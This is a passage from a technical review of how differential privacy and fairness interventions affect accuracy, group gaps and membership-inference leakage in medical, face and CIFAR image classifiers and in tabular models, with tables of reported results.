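|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DP | 89.71 | 89.46 | 90.06 | 91.64 | 88.18 | 3.46 |
| 7.89 | 87.36 | 87.12 | 87.66 | 89.72 | 85.48 | 4.24 |
| 1.06 | 84.98 | 84.69 | 85.40 | 87.69 | 82.96 | 4.73 |
| 0.29 | 83.13 | 82.66 | 83.85 | 86.47 | 81.27 | 5.20 |

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues conclude that private training largely did not amplify discrimination by age or sex. For sex, the table supports this. Women supplied only a third of the training images, yet they lost about as much AUC as men at ε = 7.89 and slightly less at ε = 0.29. The evidence on age is weaker. The gap between the youngest and oldest patients widened at each stricter level shown, although the reported standard deviations of about four points make its exact size uncertain. Accuracy shows the same tendency. Without privacy, it was 4.0 points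 higher for patients under 30 than for the rest, and at ε = 0.29 it was 7.1 points higher. (They call this measure statistical parity difference, but they define it by correct predictions, so it is an accuracy gap.)

The patients who benefited were the smallest age group, with under 3% of the training images. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues suggest that young people's X-rays are easier to read because young patients cooperate better during imaging and have fewer other illnesses. Across diagnoses, too, the loss from private training was almost unrelated to the number of examples (a correlation of 0.06), but it was larger for findings that the ordinary network already detected poorly. This agrees with the census results of Xu and colleagues, where complexity mattered more than group size.

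A second experiment used much less data and no pretraining. The network was trained to detect pancreatic cancer on 975 three-dimensional CT scans from a Munich hospital. At ε = 8 it reached an AUC of 99.3%, compared with 99.7% without privacy, and the accuracy gaps between age groups stayed small. At ε = 0.29, AUC fell to 86.8%. Compared with other patients, accuracy was then 9.0 points higher for the youngest quarter and 9.5 points lower for the third quarter by age. Without privacy, both differences were about one point or less. These figures average only three runs, but they fit the view that large group gaps appear when a private network learns its task poorly. On the X-rays, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found that pretraining seemed to help mainly under-represented groups.

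More recent medical evidence mostly concerns overall performance. Mokhtari and colleagues retested De and colleagues' changes at ε = 3 on CheXpert and on EyePACS, which contains retinal photographs for diagnosing diabetic eye disease. In a network with fixed, hand-designed filters below its trained layers, normalisation raised AUC on EyePACS from 57.1% to 66.4%, and the other four changes together added 0.3 points. On CheXpert, normalisation raised AUC from 79.2% to 81.0%, and the other changes raised it to 82.2%. Using several copies of each picture usually helped on CheXpert but not on EyePACS, so De and colleagues' CIFAR-10 recipe needs retuning for medical images.

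The accuracy lost to private training also varies widely between medical tasks. The review *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* lists a chest CT study in which accuracy fell only from 99.5% to 97.4% at ε = 8. In a study of skin-lesion photographs, it fell from 69% to 61% at ε = 10 and to about 43% at ε = 3. If weak private training widens group gaps, developers should look for them first in tasks like the skin-lesion one.

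### Objections to public pretraining

Critics of these results, including Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, object that the public images often resemble the private ones. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 both show everyday objects, so a network pretrained on ImageNet has already learned most of what it needs for CIFAR-10. Hospitals rarely have public images that are so similar to their own. In an extreme example from Mokhtari and colleagues, a large network pretrained on web images scored 99.75% on CIFAR-10 without any training on that dataset, but its AUC was only 59.1% on CheXpert and 50.7% on EyePACS. An AUC of 50% is equivalent to guessing.

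De and colleagues removed exact and near duplicates of the private pictures from JFT-4B, but not pictures that are merely similar. Berrada and colleagues found that training only the last layer was enough for ImageNet, while the other three datasets required training the whole network. They suggest that JFT-4B and ImageNet may be relatively alike, which supports the objection for that pair.

Their main reply is the X-ray experiments, in which the public photographs looked nothing like the private images. Mokhtari and colleagues' results partly support this reply, showing that dissimilar public images can help a great deal but that the benefit depends on the task. On EyePACS at ε = 8, pretraining a Wide-ResNet on ImageNet raised AUC from 57.7% to 80.8%, close to the 83.6% that the same pretrained network reached without privacy. On CheXpert at ε = 3, however, the network with hand-designed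 filters and no public data reached 82.2%, about the same as the best result from the large web-pretrained networks (82.0%). Only the last one or two layers of those large networks were trained, so full fine-tuning might have done better.

A second objection is that public images can be sensitive too. DP covers only the fine-tuning data, so someone whose photograph is in the pretraining set gets no guarantee. Berrada and colleagues do not consider this a major limitation, because non-sensitive public datasets are widely available, but they advise care in compiling them. Medical researchers do not always agree on which data need protection. Berrada and colleagues treated MIMIC-CXR as private, while Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used it for pretraining without DP. The guarantee of ε = 0.29 in the Tayebi Arasteh study therefore covers the Aachen patients but not the MIMIC-CXR patients.

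Even for the fine-tuning data, the guarantee usually covers one image, not one patient. The Aachen dataset has about four X-rays per patient. For a patient with four, the standard rule for groups of records multiplies ε by four, so an ε of 7.89 per image becomes about 32 for that patient, and δ also increases. The CT study avoided this problem because it had one scan per patient.

### Reporting epsilon without attacks

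These medical studies measured accuracy and group differences directly, but for privacy they mainly reported ε. Berrada and colleagues acknowledge that at ε = 8 the formal limit on membership inference is "nearly vacuous". They offer another interpretation, in which an attacker who knows the rest of the training set must pick the real member from several equally likely candidates. At ε = 8, with 18 or more candidates, the attacker can be right at most about half the time. This is meaningful protection against an attacker who knows little about the person, but it doesn't help much when the attacker already has someone's X-ray and wants to know whether it was in the training set.

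They ran membership inference attacks only to check their software for errors. For each privacy setting, they trained 500,000 small networks on MNIST with a blank image added to the training set and 500,000 without it. With 60,000 training images, the attack AUC for the blank image was 0.54 at ε = 1 and 0.72 at ε = 8. With only 100 training images, it reached 0.91 at ε = 8. They chose the blank image and other training settings to favour the attacker, so these figures do not estimate leakage from the X-ray networks. They do show that attack success can differ greatly at the same ε.

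Unlike studies that report only ε, *DPMLBench* (2023) compared twelve private training methods on both accuracy and resistance to attacks. However, its four datasets contain digits, clothing, everyday objects and house numbers, with no patient groups. To find out whether pretrained private networks protect old and young patients equally well, researchers would have to attack the medical networks and report the attack's true positive rate for each group.

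## Whether fairness interventions make models leak more

The experiments discussed so far added privacy protection and measured how group gaps changed. A fairness intervention may also change how much a classifier leaks about each group's training examples, because it changes how closely the classifier fits them. Researchers disagree about the direction of this effect. Leakage rose most for the worst-served people in experiments on tables of records, but average leakage fell in experiments on photographs of faces.

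### The case that fairness costs privacy

Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that a fairness constraint can make a model memorise training examples from the group the constraint is meant to help. If a model trained without the constraint classifies a small group badly, equalized odds requires its error rates on that group to match those on everyone else. When the group is too small or varied for the model to learn a general pattern, the model can still satisfy the constraint on the training data by memorising the group's examples. An attacker can then more easily tell that those examples were in the training set.

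To test this, they divided each dataset into subgroups by group and true label, such as women with a positive label. Their attack used a separate loss threshold for each subgroup, and they measured leakage as the attack's accuracy when half the examples were members. They imposed the constraint with the reductions method, which trains a series of models with different penalties for different errors and returns a random mixture of them.

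The only neural network in these experiments was small, with three hidden layers, and was trained on synthetic points instead of images. The smallest subgroup, the minority group's negative examples, made up 2% of the data. The table shows results for that subgroup under three constraints.

| Constraint | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 41.6% | 60.7% |
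| Equal opportunity | 47.4% | 39.1% | 60.5% |
| Equal false positive rates | 83.1% | 54.5% | 67.9% |
| Equalized odds | 81.2% | 53.8% | 68.3% |

For this subgroup, equalized odds raised training accuracy by 33 points but test accuracy by only 12, so much of the closer fit was memorisation. For the other three subgroups, attack accuracy changed by at most 1.3 points. The equal opportunity row also supports the explanation. That constraint covers only positive examples, so the model did not fit this subgroup more closely, and leakage stayed the same.

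The attack accuracies are less reliable than the increase between them. Chang and Shokri chose each threshold knowing the true members, a method that Kulynych and colleagues later showed to exaggerate leakage in small groups. This subgroup had only about 25 members and 25 non-members, so the best threshold would be right about 58% of the time on average even if the model leaked nothing. The unconstrained model's 60.7% is barely above that. But the same bias affects both models, so it does not explain the rise to 68.3%.

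Most of the evidence comes from decision trees, which classify a record by applying a sequence of yes-or-no tests. The largest effect was in a dataset of law students grouped by race. The worst-served subgroup, white students with the negative label, made up 2.7% of the records but belonged to the larger racial group. The effect depended on the tree's depth, the number of tests it could apply to a record.

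| Maximum depth | Attack accuracy, no constraint | Attack accuracy, equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56.1% | 58.3% |
| 10 | 71.1% | 81.8% |
| 15 | 87.4% | 95.5% |

At depth 10, the constraint raised the subgroup's training accuracy from 43.4% to 54.3%, but its test accuracy only from 10.8% to 11.8%. Among students with the negative label, the constraint cut the accuracy gap between the races from 26.7 points to 0.2 on the training data, but only from 17.8 to 11.5 on new records. The subgroup became much more exposed to membership inference, and most of the fairness gain did not carry over to new people.

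Memorisation of the worst-served subgroup cannot fully explain the added leakage. In COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, the fairness constraint lowered one subgroup's training accuracy from 92.3% to 85.7%, yet attack accuracy on that subgroup rose from 56.5% to 58.9%. The reductions method may itself add leakage because it replaces one decision tree with a mixture of trees, each of which can memorise different records.

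Chang and Shokri also tried post-processing, a fairness intervention that adjusts a trained model's outputs without refitting the model. On the synthetic data, this lowered attack accuracy for the smallest subgroup from 63.9% to 55.0%. But it equalized error rates mainly by making the model worse for other subgroups. Training accuracy on the majority group's negative examples fell from 85.6% to 48.4%.

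### Face classifiers that leaked less on average

Tian, Zhang and colleagues tested image classifiers in *When Fairness Meets Privacy* and found the opposite. They extended the work in *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy* (2025). In the main experiment, they trained a small convolutional network to tell whether people in CelebA were smiling. The training pictures were 90% one gender and 10% the other, with equal numbers of smiling and non-smiling faces. They also trained the network to label people as white or non-white on two other face datasets, UTKFace and FairFace, again with gender as the group.

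The main intervention was fair mixup, which blends examples from the two groups so that the network treats the groups more alike. The next table compares each original network with its fairer version under two attacks. The first attack trains a network on shadow-model outputs, and the second is LiRA.

| Dataset | Equalized odds difference, original → fairer | Attack accuracy, original → fairer | LiRA's TPR at 0.1% FPR, original → fairer |
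|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 21.7 → 5.6 points | 59.8% → 53.2% | 0.6% → 0.2% |
| UTKFace | 14.2 → 6.3 points | 58.5% → 52.6% | 0.9% → 0.7% |
| FairFace | 22.2 → 3.9 points | 63.6% → 63.3% | 1.3% → 0.9% |

Four other combinations of dataset, label and group gave the same result, though the reduction was sometimes small. On CelebA, Tian and colleagues also tried resampling the data, reweighting it, adding fairness constraints, and adversarial training, which here penalises the network when its internal features reveal a person's group. All four lowered attack accuracy, and the constraints and adversarial training lowered it most.

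They attribute the reduction to changes in the network's confidence. After the intervention, the network was less confident on most of the majority group's training images, which made those images look more like non-members, but it was usually more confident on the minority group's. Part of the benefit may come from ordinary regularisation. Li and colleagues found that mixup, which fair mixup resembles, lowered LiRA's success on CIFAR-10. Fair mixup also raised test accuracy on CelebA from 87.6% to 90.5%. However, blending cannot explain the results of the other four interventions.

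Nine in ten training pictures showed the majority, so these averages are a poor measure of attack accuracy on the minority. Suppose attack accuracy fell from 60% to 52% on the majority but rose from 58% to 64% on the minority. The overall figure would fall from 59.8% to 53.2%, as it did on CelebA. Tian and colleagues did not report such a split, but confidence on minority pictures did rise, as Chang and Shokri's argument predicts, so the face experiments do not refute that argument.

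### An attacker who has seen both models

Tian and colleagues found that the fairer network leaked more when the attacker could also query the original one. Both networks were trained on the same pictures. The intervention lowered confidence on most training pictures from the majority group and raised it on most from the minority group, while confidence on pictures outside the training set changed in a different pattern. An attacker can therefore learn more about whether a picture was in the training set from both networks' confidences than from either alone.

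| Dataset | Attack accuracy, original only | Attack accuracy, both networks | LiRA's TPR, original only | LiRA's TPR, both networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 59.8% | 60.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| UTKFace | 58.5% | 60.2% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| FairFace | 63.6% | 65.2% | 1.3% | 2.3% |

On CelebA, attacking both networks together was 7.4 points more accurate than attacking the fairer one alone, but only 0.8 points more accurate than attacking the original. Most of what the attacker learned was therefore available before the intervention. The gain was larger at low false positive rates, where LiRA found about twice as many members, and in larger networks. With a ResNet-18, attack accuracy rose from 59.6% for the original alone to 64.5% for both.

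The advantage also depended on how skewed the training data were. With 75% of the pictures from one gender, the attack on both networks was right 58.3% of the time, slightly less than the 58.7% for the attack on the original network alone. Tian and colleagues found that the attack grew stronger as the two networks differed more in fairness, which supports their explanation. But any second model gives an attacker a second measurement, so attacking two ordinary networks trained on the same pictures would show how much of the gain is due to fairness.

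Access to both models is plausible in some settings. Tian and colleagues suggest that an attacker could record an online service's predictions before and after an update, or report a bias to prompt the update. Partners in a joint project might also hold several versions. For an online service, the attacker would need to have queried the model with the target's photograph before the update, unless the provider still offers the old version. Downloadable models are riskier because copies of the old version remain in circulation. In every case, the developer must also have trained both versions on the target's photograph.

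The simplest precaution is to correct the bias before the first release, so that outsiders never see the original model. Returning only labels or rounded confidences would also weaken the attack, but some users need precise confidences. A hospital might use them to decide which patients to examine first.

### Why the membership signal shrinks with group size

*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* tests the dispute by subgroup, again on tabular data. It first offers a mathematical reason why small groups leak more. The derivation measures how much one training example changes the model's output on that same example. Let θ̂ be the weights after training on all n examples, θ̂₋ᵢ the weights after training without example i, and s(x) the model's raw score for x. The membership signal is

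Δᵢ = s(xᵢ) under θ̂ − s(xᵢ) under θ̂₋ᵢ.

A larger signal makes it easier to tell whether example i was in the training set. The derivation has four steps.

1. For a smooth loss, removing one example changes the weights by a predictable amount: θ̂ − θ̂₋ᵢ ≈ −(1/n) H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ. Here ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the example's loss, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss.
2. Multiplying by the gradient of the score gives the change in the score: Δᵢ ≈ −(1/n) ∇sᵢᵀ H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ.
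3. With two groups of n₀ and n₁ examples, H is a weighted average of the groups' own matrices: H = (n₀/n)H₀ + (n₁/n)H₁.
4. If only group g's own examples shape the part of the model that classifies group g, then H⁻¹ ≈ (n/n_g)H_g⁻¹ for that part. The n cancels, which leaves Δᵢ ≈ −(1/n_g) ∇sᵢᵀ H_g⁻¹∇ℓᵢ.

The signal is therefore proportional to 1/n_g. (The paper omits the minus sign, which does not affect the signal's size.) The argument depends mostly on step 4, which the researchers consider justified if the groups have clearly different features, if separate parameters serve each group, or if nearby examples from the same group determine the decision boundary. The derivation also assumes a model such as logistic regression, so it is only a guide for deep networks.

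The simplest example is a model that learns one logit for each group and ignores everything else about a person. Suppose 80% of the examples in each group are positive, so both logits are log(0.8/0.2) = 1.386. Removing one positive example from a group of 50 leaves 39 positives out of 49 and lowers the logit to 1.361, so the signal is 0.025. In a group of 5,000, the signal is 0.00025, a hundred times smaller. If the model instead used a single logit for everyone, the signal would be the same for both groups, about 0.00025.

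The small group's signal is a hundred times larger than the large group's, but the small group's logit also varies more from one random training set to the next, with a standard deviation of about 0.35 compared with 0.035. Relative to this variation, which affects how easily an attack can detect the signal, the small group's signal is ten times as large. It is still only 7% of a standard deviation, far too small for a reliable attack. The derivation helps explain why small groups leak more, but not why deep networks leak as much as they do.

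The formula also suggests that giving a group more weight need not make it leak more. If every example in the group gets weight w, each one has w times as much influence, but H_g also grows w times larger, so the two effects cancel. Adding synthetic examples should lower the signal by increasing n_g, provided they contain new information rather than nearly copying the real ones.

### Five interventions compared by subgroup

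*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* measured leakage for each subgroup in a synthetic dataset and ten versions of six real ones, including bank, court, law school and medical records. The models were decision trees, neural networks and random forests, which combine many trees. One of the attacks is a version of LiRA that, as the paper describes it, fits its two Gaussians to a whole subgroup instead of to each record. It therefore accounts less well than the original attack for how hard each example is.

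| Intervention | What it does | Effect on leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Changes how much each combination of group and label counts in training | Small reductions in trees and neural networks |
| Synthetic data | Adds or removes examples to balance outcomes between groups | Reductions on the bank and court records; increases for some subgroups in neural networks |
| Disparate impact remover | Alters the features so that they reveal less about the group | Sometimes up, sometimes down |
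| Reductions method | Imposes a fairness constraint during training | The largest reductions in random forests; poor results in trees and neural networks |
| Calibrated equalized odds | Adjusts the outputs after training | Attack close to guessing |

Chang and Shokri also used the reductions method, so the same intervention can help or harm privacy depending on the model. One possible reason is that a random forest is already a mixture of trees, so the method adds less to what it can memorise. Random forests also leaked more than the other models to begin with on the bank and medical records, which left more room for improvement.

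Calibrated equalized odds protected members, but its effect on accuracy was unpredictable. With decision trees on the court records, it raised accuracy from 69% to 98% for non-white defendants with an unfavourable label and lowered it from 60% to 35% for those with a favourable one. On the synthetic data, accuracy on the majority group's negative examples fell from 88% to 5%. An attack on such a model may fail simply because the model's outputs contain little useful information about anyone.

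Apart from calibrated equalized odds, the interventions usually changed overall accuracy by at most three points, although changes for single subgroups reached 33 points. The smallest subgroups generally remained the most exposed regardless of the intervention. These results contradict any general rule that improving fairness reduces privacy, but they give no reason to expect fairness interventions to protect small groups.

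### Rare groups in image classifiers

In *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025) ran the subgroup comparison on images. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on CelebA and Waterbirds, with the same groups as Sagawa and colleagues, such as blond men and waterbirds on land. They attacked each group separately with LiRA, using 32 shadow models.

They compared ordinary training with two interventions. Group DRO concentrates on the group with the highest loss. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer of a trained network, using equal numbers of pictures from each group. The table shows the worst group's accuracy and the TPR for the most exposed group, at a false positive rate of 0.1% for CelebA and about 3% for Waterbirds, whose rarest group has only 56 pictures.

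| Training | CelebA: worst-group test accuracy | CelebA: TPR | Waterbirds: worst-group test accuracy | Waterbirds: TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.7% | 4.61% | 34.3% | 30.9% |
| Group DRO | 86.1% | 4.56% | 78.1% | 31.1% |
| DFR | 84.0% | 4.77% | 77.7% | 33.2% |

Both interventions roughly doubled the worst group's accuracy, but neither changed its leakage by more than the measurement error. In the least exposed group on CelebA, the TPR was about 0.27% under all three kinds of training.

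Experiments by Sagawa and colleagues suggested that group DRO would also reduce the rarest group's leakage, by narrowing the gap between its training and test accuracy. In the new CelebA experiment, the gap narrowed from 20.2 to 5.7 points, but the attack found as many members as before. DFR was unlikely to reduce leakage because it leaves the earlier layers unchanged, where Feldman and Zhang found that most memorisation happens.

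Zhang and colleagues trained all their shadow models in the ordinary way, even when the target used group DRO or DFR. An attacker who trained the shadow models the same way as the target might do better. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the interventions did not protect the rare group, but weaker evidence that they did not expose it further. On Waterbirds, Zhang and colleagues also found higher memorisation scores for the rare groups under group DRO than under ordinary training, which is a reason to repeat the attack with matching shadow models.

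### Adding differential privacy

DP should limit any leakage that a fairness intervention adds. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* combined the interventions with private random forests and with neural networks trained with DP-SGD. For most subgroups in the real datasets, attack accuracy fell to within two points of guessing, regardless of the intervention. The main exception was the smallest subgroup in the synthetic data, which follows Chang and Shokri's design. That subgroup has only about 50 examples, so some of its remaining measured leakage may again be noise.

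Test accuracy changed very unevenly when private random forests replaced ordinary ones on the court records. The next table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Intervention | White, unfavourable label | Non-white, unfavourable label | White, favourable label | Non-white, favourable label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +13.9 | +12.8 | −36.7 | −29.9 |
| Reweighing | +17.1 | +14.7 | −43.0 | −31.4 |
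| Reductions method | +20.8 | +24.7 | −43.4 | −54.4 |

With the reductions method, accuracy on both subgroups with a favourable label dropped below 5% because the private model predicted the unfavourable label for nearly everyone. A model that gives everyone the same label satisfies equalized odds perfectly and leaks nothing, but it is useless. The researchers found that fairness measures often improved under DP because lower accuracy narrowed the gaps between groups. In further tests on the court records at ε = 3 and ε = 5, accuracy fell by up to 49 points for white defendants with a favourable label, the smallest subgroup, and the model usually still leaked measurable information about them.

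There is less evidence from images. When Tian and colleagues trained on CelebA with DP at ε = 0.85, the accuracy of the attack using both networks fell from 60.6% to 53.4%, and LiRA did no better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues found that a stricter ε could protect CelebA's most exposed group better, but with lower accuracy on the worst-served group. On Waterbirds, where they trained without pretraining, leakage hardly changed between ε = 1 and ε = 128. If a developer releases two private models trained on the same pictures, their ε values add up, so two models at ε = 0.85 have a combined guarantee of ε = 1.7.

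### Why the findings differ

Part of the disagreement comes from averaging. Tian and colleagues measured leakage over all training pictures, most of which showed the majority group, while Chang and Shokri measured it for each subgroup, so both results could be true of the same model. But averaging does not explain why Chang and Shokri found a clear increase in the worst-served subgroup while Zhang and colleagues found almost none. That difference may depend on how much the interventions improved accuracy on training examples compared with new ones.

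| Experiment | Gain in training accuracy, worst-served group | Gain in test accuracy | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law students, decision tree, equalized odds | 10.9 points | 1.0 point | Rose |
| Synthetic points, neural network, equalized odds | 33.4 points | 12.2 points | Rose |
| CelebA, ResNet-50, group DRO | 29.0 points | 43.4 points | Unchanged |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50, group DRO | 43.6 points | 43.8 points | Unchanged |

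Leakage rose where the model fitted the rare group's training examples much better without improving as much on new ones. The pretrained image networks could meet the fairness objective by learning something general about the group, whereas the decision tree mostly memorised individual examples. This pattern fits Chang and Shokri's explanation and shows why their result need not apply to every image classifier, but four experiments with different attacks can't establish it as a rule.

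Developers can also check easily for a warning sign: if an intervention raises a group's training accuracy much more than its test accuracy, the group has probably become more exposed. A group can still be exposed without this sign. CelebA's rarest group remained about 17 times as exposed as its safest one even after the gap between training and test accuracy had narrowed. An audit would therefore still have to attack each group separately, using shadow models trained with the same intervention. It would also have to cover any earlier version of the model that outsiders could have queried.

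## One study of all three: CIFAR-10S and CelebA

Most of the experiments so far compared accuracy with either leakage or group differences. Hassanpour and colleagues measured all three on the same image classifiers. They added six changes to a plain network's training, one after another, and recorded accuracy, attack AUC and bias, with and without differential privacy. The changes raised accuracy on every dataset and bias wherever the team measured it, but their effect on leakage varied. Some of the leakage figures may be misleading because, on the artificially biased data, the attack could have detected an image's colour instead of its membership.

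### Colour as a stand-in for gender

The main biased dataset is CIFAR-10S (S for "skewed"), a version of CIFAR-10 from *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*. Each class has 5,000 training images. In five classes, 95% of the images are in colour and 5% are grey, and the other five classes have the opposite mix. The training set is therefore half colour and half grey, but each class has only 250 images of its rarer kind. The two test sets are colour and grey copies of the same 10,000 images, so colour does not predict the class at test time.

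Networks trained on this data use colour as a clue anyway. In the original experiments, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10S classified 89.0% of the colour test images correctly, while a network trained only on grey images reached 93.0% on the same test. The first network had learned that a colour image probably belongs to one of the five classes whose training images were mostly in colour. In the same way, a network might link an activity to women because most of its training pictures of that activity show women. *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* acknowledges that the analogy is loose, since colour is much simpler than gender and easier for a network to detect.

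Hassanpour and colleagues also built CIFAR-100S, which applies the same skew to CIFAR-100, and tried a milder skew of 75% to 25%. For a more realistic test, they used CelebA and 34 of its facial attributes, such as smiling or baldness. On average, 80% of the people with a given attribute belong to the same gender.

They trained a 16-layer Wide-ResNet from scratch for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10S, and used a 28-layer one pretrained on ImageNet for the other datasets. They ran each experiment five times and reported the median.

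### Sharpness-aware training

Five of the six changes are those that De and colleagues used to improve private training: group normalisation, a better batch size, weight standardisation, several altered copies of each picture, and averaged weights. A better batch size meant a large one for private training (4,096 images on CIFAR-10) and a small one for ordinary training (32 images). The listed settings for CelebA include no altered copies, so those networks apparently had only five of the six changes.

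The sixth change, sharpness-aware training, looks for weights at which the loss is low and stays low when the weights change slightly. It minimises

max L(w + e) over all e with ‖e‖ ≤ ρ,

where L is the training loss, w is the weights and ρ is a small radius. Each step has three parts.

1. Compute the gradient g at the current weights and move a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, to w + ρg/‖g‖.
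2. Compute the gradient again at this worse position.
3. Return to w and take an ordinary training step with the second gradient.

Suppose a network has one weight and two minima with equal loss. At a distance d from the minimum, the loss has risen by 50d² at the first and 0.5d² at the second. Within a distance of ρ = 0.05, the value used for CIFAR-10, the loss therefore rises by at most 0.125 around the first minimum and 0.00125 around the second. Sharpness-aware training tends to lead to the second, flatter minimum, which often gives better accuracy on new images.

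Under differential privacy, this method would have to add noise to both gradients, and Park and colleagues proved that it needs twice the privacy budget. Their alternative, DP-SAT, chooses the direction in part 1 from the previous step's gradient. That gradient is already noisy, so reusing it uses no extra privacy budget.

When Hassanpour and colleagues replaced DP-SGD with DP-SAT, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 79.06% to 81.11% at ε = 8, and from 45.13% to 45.94% at ε = 1. The 81.11% is higher than the 79.5% that De and colleagues reported for a network of the same size, but slightly lower than the 81.4% they reached with a larger one. The 45.94% is far below their 56.8% at ε = 1.

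Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, warn that private training adds so much randomness that a single lucky run can look like a new record. Only seven of the 11 private training methods they retested fully achieved their claimed gains in new settings. The two-point gain from DP-SAT at ε = 8 is probably not luck, because it comes from five runs and is several times the standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.7 points.

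Sharpness-aware minimization, which seeks flatter minima, can improve accuracy but leak more membership information. *Membership Privacy Risks of Sharpness Aware Minimization* (Kim, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) compared it with ordinary SGD, using 256 networks for each and no differential privacy.

| Dataset and training | Test accuracy | LiRA's AUC | LiRA's TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SGD | 92.3% | 0.730 | 8.8% |
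| CIFAR-10, sharpness-aware | 93.1% | 0.764 | 12.5% |
| CIFAR-100, SGD | 67.7% | 0.926 | 27.0% |
| CIFAR-100, sharpness-aware | 69.1% | 0.937 | 31.0% |

They attribute both effects to rare subtypes. Clear but unusual pictures, such as tigers in water, had higher memorisation scores under sharpness-aware training, and most of the method's accuracy gain came from unusual test pictures. This fits Feldman's argument that memorising rare examples improves accuracy. They also found that the method makes a network's confidence on unseen images vary less, so fewer non-members get the extremely high confidence that would make an attacker mistake them for members.

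### Attacks from a standard library

Hassanpour and colleagues measured leakage with four attacks from Google's TensorFlow Privacy library. Two attacks apply a threshold, one to the network's confidence and the other to the entropy of its confidences. The other two train a classifier, either a small neural network or a random forest, to separate members from non-members. The results give the AUC of the strongest attack, which was the small neural network in all but one setting.

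These attacks take little computation because they require no retraining, which Song and Marn (2020) call the approach's biggest advantage in *Introducing a New Privacy Testing Library in TensorFlow*. As *Attacks against Machine Learning Privacy (Part 2)* (2021) explains, the library trains the attack classifier on the target network's own outputs for known members and non-members, instead of training shadow models. An outsider would not know which examples were members, so the test suits a developer auditing a network. Training this way also lets the classifier learn any difference between the two sets of outputs, whatever its cause.

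Unlike LiRA, none of the four attacks adjusts for how hard each picture is to classify. The results also include no TPR at a low false positive rate. An AUC near 0.5 from these attacks therefore doesn't show that the most exposed pictures are safe.

### What the changes did

The table compares each baseline network with the same network after all six changes. Accuracy on the skewed datasets is the average over the colour and grey test sets.

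| Dataset and training | Accuracy | Attack AUC | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no DP | 71.1% → 92.3% | 0.55 → 0.65 | – |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | 49.5% → 81.1% | 0.55 → 0.53 | – |
| CIFAR-100, no DP | 67.6% → 91.1% | 0.58 → 0.66 | – |
| CIFAR-100, ε = 8 | 41.4% → 83.8% | 0.57 → 0.56 | – |
| CIFAR-10S, no DP | 66.6% → 86.0% | 0.85 → 0.85 | 0.01 → 0.09 |
| CIFAR-10S, ε = 8 | 53.7% → 65.3% | 0.85 → 0.82 | 0.04 → 0.15 |
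| CIFAR-100S, no DP | 57.8% → 72.2% | 0.76 → 0.71 | 0.11 → 0.21 |
| CIFAR-100S, ε = 8 | 19.3% → 37.3% | 0.65 → 0.68 | 0.10 → 0.27 |

(For the ordinary CIFAR-100S network, the text of the preprint gives a final bias of 0.27, but two of its tables give 0.21.)

Skewed training data reduced accuracy more in the private networks than in the ordinary ones. With all six changes, the ordinary network was 6.3 points less accurate on CIFAR-10S than on CIFAR-10, and the private one was 15.8 points less accurate. On CIFAR-100S, where each class has only 25 images of its rarer kind, the ordinary network lost 18.9 points and the private one lost 46.5. This result agrees with earlier evidence that private training learns poorly from small groups, and it does not depend on how well the attacks work.

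Adding the changes one at a time shows where leakage and bias rose.

| Changes so far | CIFAR-10 accuracy, no DP | CIFAR-10 attack AUC, no DP | CIFAR-10S bias, no DP | CIFAR-10S bias, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 71.1% | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| + group normalisation | 76.1% | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| + better batch size | 83.7% | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| + weight standardisation | 84.3% | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
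| + altered copies | 91.6% | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| + averaged weights | 91.6% | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| + sharpness-aware training | 92.3% | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Bias grew gradually, but almost all of the rise in attack AUC came from weight standardisation, which raised it from 0.54 to 0.67 while adding only 0.6 points of accuracy. The first two changes had added 12.6 points of accuracy without raising AUC. So the extra leakage on CIFAR-10 was not a general consequence of higher accuracy.

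Weight standardisation alone does not explain the rise in AUC. When Hassanpour and colleagues added only this change to the baseline, AUC rose only to 0.58. On CIFAR-100, the largest increase came from changing the batch size. They always added the changes in the same order, and they note that other orders and partial combinations remain untested. The rise in bias is also hard to attribute to individual changes. Each change raised bias on CIFAR-10S when tested alone. Without DP, these separate increases add up to 0.16, twice the 0.08 that all six changes caused together.

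The final CIFAR-10 network without DP had training and held-out accuracies only 0.26 points apart, yet its attack AUC was 0.65. The attack must therefore have relied mainly on differences in confidence that did not change the predicted label. Hassanpour and colleagues also tracked one exposed aeroplane picture through training and found that the attack classified it as a member with high confidence well before early stopping would have ended training. A single picture is weak evidence, but it agrees with the earlier finding that early stopping gives little protection unless it ends training while accuracy is still low.

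### How equal accuracy can hide bias

The private CIFAR-10S network classified 65.41% of colour images and 65.25% of grey images correctly. It was almost perfectly fair as measured by the accuracy gap, but its bias was 0.15 on a scale with a maximum of 0.5.

A bias of 0.15 means that, on average, 65% of the predictions for a class fell on the more favoured kind of image, when the share should have been 50%. The following hypothetical network has the same bias and nearly the same accuracy.

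| | Colour test images | Grey test images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the mainly colour classes | 80% | 50% |
| Accuracy on the mainly grey classes | 50% | 80% |
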